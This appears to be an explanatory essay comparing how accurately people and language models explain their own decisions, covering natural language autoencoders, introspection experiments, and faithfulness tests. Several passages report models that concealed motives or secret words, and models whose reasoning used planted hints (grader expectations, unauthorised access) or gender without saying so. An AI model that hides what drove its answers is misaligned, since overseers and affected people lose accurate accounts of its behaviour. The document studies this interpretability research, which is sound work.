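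According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, auditors with the new tool found the motive only 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. But auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. The researchers made the task easier by choosing a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. A verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

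The descriptions often contain invented details. One for a poem about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the poem. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the text the model was reading. False claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to detect.

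The computation required is another obstacle. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation, so covering a whole transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

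Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training method because a description can give the reconstructor enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, if a bank clerk describes Ana's file as "the woman in the red coat who came in on Tuesday", a colleague who was there could fetch the right file, although the description contains nothing about her finances. The description would work just as well if the coat had actually been orange, as long as nobody else's coat looked similar.

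There is good evidence that this happens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. In an experiment on a small open model, researchers replaced the initial training text with entirely implausible descriptions. The resulting system rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but nearly everything it wrote was still implausible.

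One possible cause is a private code, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor learn to use words in ways that people wouldn't understand. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also scores descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor, to avoid relying on a pair that shares such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their own systems. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, although a description without a hidden code can still be false.

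A stronger test is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

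In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the model's instructions contained a formula rewarding even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description led to more odd answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think it shows only that the activation affects the choice. They say the edit may have worked like an extra instruction, and the activation might represent the wording of the task or a tendency towards one answer rather than a belief. Their objection to the word "belief" seems right, but knowing that this activation influenced the answer is still useful to an engineer.

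### Later tests

Ana would want to know what caused her refusal, and natural language autoencoders have done badly on such questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function, whose inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30.

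They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to natural language autoencoders didn't improve its predictions, and neither did access to sparse autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The experiment excluded tools that intervene in the model, so it isn't evidence against patching. It does suggest that someone who can rerun the model should start by editing prompts. A full investigation using that method cost about $1 to $2.

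Other results are more favourable. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers generated descriptions of how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that was in the model's activations but that it couldn't report.

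Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. But they found that longer training on reconstruction could make the descriptions less useful. Scores for identifying a book's period and for mentioning a plausible method of solving a maths problem rose and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Scores on their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

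Even an accurate description covers only one moment in a calculation. When open models solved competition maths problems without written working, the descriptions sometimes included a relevant formula or intermediate value but rarely a coherent series of steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal the procedure a model follows. To find that procedure, researchers still need to trace connections and test them by intervening.

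### The steps people can report

Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head can usually describe the steps. They might have carried a 1, or added 60 and taken 1 away. Their mistakes can support the account, since a person who forgets to carry gets 85. But they can't say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15, which just seems to come to mind. They know even less about how they recognised the printed figures. People aren't aware of their brains detecting edges or combining the images from both eyes, and no amount of reflection will reveal how it happens.

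Courts can test an eyewitness's account without knowing what the neurons in the witness's visual system did. A lawyer who doubts the account asks about the lighting, the distance and whether the witness needs glasses. For the same reason, Doshi-Velez and colleagues left a system's internal calculations out of their definition of an explanation.

The addition example is troubling because people can usually report accurately that they carried the 1, but the same description from Claude 3.5 Haiku did not match what it had done. However, an engineer can suppress a feature inside the model and see its answer change from 95 to 98, whereas a lawyer can't intervene in a witness's reasoning in this way.

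## How accurately people explain their own decisions

The reasons for a judgement are harder to check than the steps of a calculation. If a loan officer says he refused Ana because of her debt, researchers cannot directly observe whether it influenced him, so they need other evidence. The simplest approach is to show some participants in an experiment a version of the case with one detail changed, see whether their decisions differ from the other participants', and ask them whether the detail mattered.

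### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described many experiments of this kind, including several of their own. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had any effect when the researchers asked about it directly.

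In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it, but most people didn't think of this until Maier casually set a cord in motion. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the moving cord had helped. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of them said this hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

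People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact.

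Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by thinking of something that would plausibly lead to it, rather than by remembering how they made it. If someone says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there, she may be relying on a general belief about why people enjoy parties, plus a quick check that her worst enemies weren't there. Her answer could well be right, because such beliefs often are. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

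Nisbett and Bellows made this comparison in an experiment. Participants read a file about a woman applying to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the woman on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who hadn't seen the file guessed what the effects would be.

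| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count. The observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98.

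### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledged that, in some experiments, the detail they changed might have altered the decision even though another factor mattered more, so a participant who named that other factor could have been right.

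*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that their review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also argues that the comparison with observers is confounded, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If a loan officer remembers that debt decided Ana's case, and a stranger guesses debt because lenders usually care about it, their agreement doesn't show that the officer was guessing too.

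Another limitation is that the experiments measured effects on groups. The stockings experiment shows that position influenced some shoppers, but not which ones. A shopper who would have picked the same pair wherever it lay was correct to say that its position hadn't mattered.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it.

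Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). The figure rises to at most 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Their explanations of the switched choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. A few described the face they had really chosen, so their explanations apparently still contained part of the original reason. For example, one participant praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn.

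The researchers called this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. At least 60 studies have since reproduced it for choices including political opinions, investments and jams, according to *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024). People are more likely to notice a switch when they have a strong preference.

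Vogel cites evidence that participants fail to notice the switch, rather than noticing it and being too polite to mention it. People miss many switches even when told to look for them, and their pupils react almost the same way to a missed switch as to an ordinary trial. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain the effect, because participants in one study were 84% accurate on a recognition test afterwards.

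Choice blindness shows that a sincere, confident and detailed explanation can be false, but not that people's explanations of their real choices are usually false. The participants had received false evidence about what they had chosen, so a true explanation would have contradicted the photograph in front of them. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that invented reasons are the norm, but their experiment can't establish this because it had no independent way to check the explanations people gave when the photographs weren't switched.

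### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

To check explanations of real choices, researchers can estimate how much each factor mattered to a person and compare this with what the person says. Suppose a loan officer looks at many pairs of applicants and picks the one he would rather lend to. The researchers assume that he values each applicant according to

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is an attribute, such as income or debt, and each w is the weight he gives it. A computer finds the weights that best predict his choices. If he repeatedly prefers applicants with low debts to those with high incomes, debt gets a larger weight. He then states the weights he thinks he used, and the researchers compare the two sets. The same test works on a language model, since it needs only choices and a stated account of them.

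Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that studies in the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed that everyone decides by adding up weighted attributes. They also tested for three common shortcuts: considering only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute the person cares about, or noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Adding up weighted attributes without any of these shortcuts best described only 40% of their participants.

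Their five studies had 1,144 participants. In three of them, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two of these three studies used hypothetical rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut.

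| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home-rental studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. It was easy for these participants to describe their choices accurately. Someone who chose only by size and said so would have a correlation of exactly 1, while someone who named the wrong attribute would have one of −0.125. But the second row of the table shows that these participants account for only a little of the overall accuracy. People were less accurate about which method they used, though they still did much better than the 17% expected from guessing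 among the six possible methods.

### Observers and experts

The other 421 participants were observers. Each saw all of one original participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Observers earned more for accurate answers, but the original participants had no such incentive.

The observers' average correlations with the fitted weights were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people they observed. The original participants therefore passed a harder version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, one in which the observers had seen the actual choices. The observers' results also show that an outsider can learn a lot about someone's reasons just by watching what they choose.

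Morris and colleagues consider introspection the most plausible source of the advantage, but they can't rule out others. Someone who once hated living in a small flat could infer that size had mattered to them, without having observed themselves choosing. If people were relying on such knowledge, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers demographically similar to the person they were judging also did no better than other observers.

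The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. The experts also predicted, on average, that 36% of people would correctly identify their own method, which was almost exactly right.

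People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personal characteristic that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it. For example, people who rated themselves as insightful about their own thoughts were no more accurate than others. So if a loan officer assured Ana that he understood his own thinking, she would learn little about whether his explanation of the decision was accurate.

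### Choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using a similar method. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. The researchers estimated how much each person valued every level of each attribute, and calculated the attribute's weight as

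weight = 100 × (value of best level − value of worst level) / (sum of these differences for all attributes)

An attribute gets a large weight if moving from its worst level to its best makes a big difference to the person. Participants then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute.

In the first study, whose 191 participants included parents and non-parents, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.52. Even simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly scored only 0.79, because some error is unavoidable when estimating weights from choices. The real participants' stated weights favoured a different school from their fitted weights in 18% of choices. The figure was 16% for a separate group of 202 parents of high-school-age children. Giving participants an overall grade for each school didn't make their reports more accurate.

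The two research groups' correlations are less comparable than they look, because Morris and colleagues compared the weights of different attributes within one person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared different people's weights for one attribute.

| | Fitted weights for income, debt and missed payments | Stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| First officer | 60, 30, 10 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Second officer | 50, 30, 20 | 60, 30, 10 |

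Each officer ranks the three factors correctly, and the correlation between stated and actual weights is above 0.99 for each officer. But the officer who claims to give income more weight actually gives it less, so the correlation between officers for income is −1. To learn what mattered most to one officer, a person needs that officer's stated weights to be accurate relative to each other, but to learn which officer is harder on applicants with missed payments, they need the stated weights to be accurate when compared between officers.

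The number of choices may also matter. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) argue in a separate paper on their method, *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards simple strategies they might not normally use, such as using one attribute. This could help explain why so many people in the home-rental studies used only one. It can't fully explain the accuracy Morris and colleagues found, because people who considered several attributes were also accurate.

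If we use a person's stated weights to predict which of the three schools they would choose, the prediction matches that of the fitted weights 82% of the time. A random pick would match about a third of the time. The stated weights are therefore a useful but imperfect explanation, and would mislead someone about 18% of the choices.

### Professionals

In early studies, professionals also misjudged their own weights, even though they make similar decisions repeatedly and have often learned explicit rules for them. Most of these studies tested clinical psychologists, who diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, or stockbrokers, who judged whether companies were financially sound. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights. In one study of 13 stockbrokers, which Vogel cites, the correlation between the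 two was only 0.34.

Nisbett and Wilson noted that almost all the studies in the review had nevertheless found some agreement between the weights people reported and the weights they used, unlike most of the other evidence they had collected. They attributed this agreement to training. A psychologist who has learned that a high score on a particular scale indicates severe illness can correctly report relying on that scale without having observed her own thinking. To test for this, they suggested asking professionals for their weights before they see any cases, or asking what weights a colleague would use. If a stockbroker's description of a colleague's weights predicts his own choices as well as his self-report does, the self-report shows no special insight.

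*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* tested whether 32 British family doctors could pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included other doctors' policies. They recognised the policies they had stated no better than the ones researchers had fitted to their prescriptions. Recognising a policy is easier than stating it, so this result doesn't measure how accurate the doctors' descriptions were.

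Vogel reports that Ben Newell and David Shanks criticise these studies on two grounds. Researchers often asked people how much weight they had given each factor only after a long series of judgements, when they may have forgotten some of what they did. Researchers also assumed that professionals add up weighted factors, although many may use simpler rules. Both problems could make professionals look less self-aware than they are. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to assume that a loan officer or a judge describes his own weights more accurately than someone choosing a flat does.

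### Which decisions people report well

The findings conflict less than the researchers' conclusions do, because the tasks were so different. Morris and colleagues gave people a table of nine labelled attributes, each a sensible reason for choosing a home or a film. They told people to notice how they were choosing, and asked about the same attributes immediately afterwards. In the stockings and cord experiments, the influence was something people wouldn't think of as a reason, and nobody had asked them to watch for it.

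Both kinds of result could hold for the same decision. Position wasn't one of the nine factors, so someone could report all nine weights perfectly and still not know that they tended to favour the option on the right. Morris and colleagues say that if their models fail to capture how people really chose, people will look less accurate than they are. That is reasonable for errors in estimating the listed weights, but the method can't test whether people know about unlisted influences.

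A loan officer might therefore be right that he cares more about debt than income, but unaware that he is more lenient towards well-dressed applicants. Morris and colleagues warn that people may also be less accurate about social decisions, because they may not want to know about their biases or admit to them. These biases are often what matters most in a discrimination case. Asking the officer for his reasons is a poor way to find out whether he is biased, although it is a reasonable way to learn about his general priorities.

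### Explaining a decision years later

Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered it a human strength that people can explain a decision after the fact. In their example, a doctor gives her reasons only when a patient sues. They assume that she still knows what those reasons were.

The experiments support the weaker claim that people can nearly always produce an explanation when asked. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments took only seconds to explain choices they had never made. Morris and colleagues collected their accurate reports straight after the task, and those reports described a general approach to 100 choices rather than the reason for any one of them. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to fall with time, as people forget what influenced them and fill the gaps with conventional explanations.

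Knowing their general approach can still help people explain an old decision. If a doctor knows that she usually weighs a patient's age heavily, and the file shows that this patient was 80, she can infer from the record that age probably affected her diagnosis. But this inference fails if her approach has changed or the file is incomplete. People therefore also need stored information to explain an old decision accurately, although they can give a fluent answer without it.

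A lender could test a loan officer's account of his priorities by giving him made-up applications and comparing the weight he says he gives each factor with the weight estimated from his choices. The test would measure how he decides now, so it wouldn't show how he reached his earlier decision to refuse Ana a loan.

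## How accurately language models explain their own decisions

A language model's explanation of a decision is easier to test than a loan officer's. If a model refused Ana a loan, a researcher could give it her application again with one detail changed, see whether the decision changed, and check whether the model's explanation had mentioned that detail. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so this can show whether the detail mattered in her particular case. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people because people remember their earlier choices.

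### Planted hints

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint toward one answer the second time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 for models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Suggested answers and patterns in the position of earlier answers both influenced the models, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Similarly, shoppers in the stockings experiment never cited position as a reason for their choice.

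In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models, which have extra training in working through problems at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. They answered 498 academic questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases on average, while individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

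Young also scored the same cases with a keyword search and used a panel of three models to settle the unclear ones. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the answers.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
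| Data attached to the question includes this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint ranks second from bottom on one measure and top on the other. If a model notes that the professor favours B and then argues for B on other grounds, the keyword search counts an acknowledgement, but the judge may not. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate also differed between studies, at 39% in Chen's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints, scoring method and model version were used.

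The written reasoning is also more informative than the final reply. Using keywords alone, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but his prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so a short reply that left out the hint wasn't necessarily evasive. The gap still matters to Ana, because a lender would probably send her the reply and not the reasoning.

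Even a model's reasoning may have little connection with its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. After the researchers removed statements about where the answer came from, the reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. Overall similarity could miss one decisive sentence, but other researchers have used probes to find models that settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports.

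Like Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, hint tests are limited because researchers choose influences they expect the explanation to omit. The tests also don't count anything else the explanation gets right. A model could score 100% by mentioning every hint, including those it didn't use.

### Stated weights

A fairer test of ordinary explanations compares the weights a model reports with the weights that best fit its choices, as Morris and colleagues did with people. But a model could do well on this test by guessing that most people like large flats and high ceilings. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by giving models random preferences. They gave each of 100 characters a different kind of choice, with Macbeth choosing between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five weights drawn at random from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was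 as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without showing the models the weights.

The models learned the preferences well, since the weights fitted to their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

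| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the random preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense would have been almost useless. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain part of the accuracy here, because the preferences weren't random.

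Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the best human result, the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for choices between homes. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because Morris and colleagues averaged each person's correlation, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all the characters' attributes.

In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people.

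This is good evidence that newer models can describe a series of choices accurately, but they may have had help that people didn't. The models made their choices before reporting their weights, so unless the researchers cleared the conversation in between, a model could have reread its choices and worked out the weights from them, much as Morris and colleagues' observers did for other people. If it had picked the larger home nine times out of ten, for example, it could have inferred that size carried a large weight. Plunkett and colleagues ruled this out by never asking for choices and weights in the same conversation. The difference matters for Ana because a model that decides only her application has no earlier choices to reread.

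### Predicting what a model will do next

Anyone who understands why a model refused Ana should be better at predicting how it will treat similar applicants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models, acting as observers, then predicted its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers drew most cases from real datasets, because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense, and chose pairs that differed in no more than two features.

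Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers correctly predict 80% of a model's decisions without its explanations and 85% with them. The gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%, so the explanations removed a quarter of the observers' errors. The gain is zero if the explanations don't help and negative if they make predictions worse.

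All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. A gain of 100% isn't a realistic target, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6%, and the researchers estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family had higher gains, but the commercial models had no clear trend with size.

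The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and about 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and women. An observer who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to choose to continue again, but it chose to swerve. Gender had made the difference, although the explanation hadn't mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

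Moral dilemmas like this one had the lowest average gain, at 6.0%, while predictions of diabetes had the highest, at 42.8%. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features. This suggests that most misleading explanations weren't concealing the use of sensitive features. That is reassuring on average, but an average wouldn't help an applicant whose case resembled the dilemma.

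The test doesn't establish why the explanations helped. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped almost as much, so a model's access to its own workings can't account for most of the gain. The test also gave the models no obvious incentive to mislead, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold if it had.

### Naming the smallest change

Harry Mayne also led *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a more exact kind of explanation, in which a model states what would have changed its decision. The tasks were small enough for the researchers to test every possible input. In one, seven models predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so they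 knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter each person's details so that it would give the opposite answer, and checked in a new conversation whether it did.

| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that reversed the answer (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Changes that were exactly the smallest possible (average of three tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

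When the models were free to make any change, they usually found one that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to work. For Ana, the first kind of answer would be that she could get the loan with an income of 100, no debt and no missed payments, which is true but useless. The second kind would be the false claim that an income of 52 would be enough.

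The researchers ruled out the possibility that the models' answers were too inconsistent to have a definite boundary. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed changes still failed under every wording. They also ruled out an inability to calculate which change was smallest, because o3 picked the closest of four houses every time in a separate test. Yet o3 found the smallest change that would reverse its own answer about a house's price in only 23.9% of cases, the best result of the seven models.

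A more likely explanation is that the models didn't try to predict their own decisions. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but wrote as though another system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

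A model can also appear more consistent than it is if the test takes place in the original conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to revise an input so that their answer would change, and then to answer the revised version. On census data and maths problems, models were more likely to give the intended answer if the conversation still included their earlier answer and the request. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B revised a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a new conversation.

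Running the model once more shows whether a proposed change would alter its decision, so nobody has to rely on the model's explanation. If Ana's model refuses an income of 50,000 and accepts 100,000, software can test the midpoint, keep the half of the range where the decision changes, and repeat. About six runs would find the required income to the nearest thousand, as long as a higher income never turns an approval back into a refusal. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also checks whether a model changes the words that people consider important. A model could pass that check with changes that look sensible but don't alter its decision.

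### Rough accuracy and exact boundaries

The lender's formula shows how models can report their weights fairly well and help observers predict their decisions, yet be unable to name the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Suppose a language model decides exactly as the formula does but reports slightly wrong weights, claiming to deduct 0.4 for each thousand of debt instead of 0.5, and 12 for a missed payment instead of 10. The stated and actual weights have a correlation above 0.99.

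| Application | Score with actual weights | Score with stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25, refuse | 26, refuse |
| Ben | 30, approve | 30, approve |
| Cleo | 36, approve | 40, approve |
| Dan | 35, approve | 36, approve |
| Ana with an income of 54 | 29, refuse | 30, approve |

Someone using the stated weights would correctly predict the decisions on all four real applicants. But the same weights imply that Ana would get the loan with an income of 54, when she would actually need 55. Predictions about other applicants can be correct despite small errors in the weights, because most applicants are some distance from the threshold. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision means locating the threshold itself, so any error in the weights can make the answer wrong.

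The results are probably poor partly because models asked for a small change tend to make it too small. If their small errors were equally likely to go in either direction, about half of the proposed changes would still work, but only 36% did.

The hint tests measure whether a model mentions an influence that wasn't on the list of factors it was asked about. A model, like a person, could report the weights of income, debt and missed payments perfectly and still leave out an unlisted influence, such as a note from a manager.

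### Training models to explain themselves

Training a model to explain its decisions faithfully is harder than training it to answer correctly, because the right explanation depends on what that model does. A detail that changes one model's decision may have no effect on another's, or on the same model's after more training. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore worked out the correct explanation from the model's own behaviour at each training step.

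In one of their illustrations, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", and the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. Since the word changed the answer, the explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should have left it out. The model earns a reward when

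mention = influence

where each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two across many cases. This avoids the weakness of the hint tests, because mentioning the inserted word every time gives a correlation of zero.

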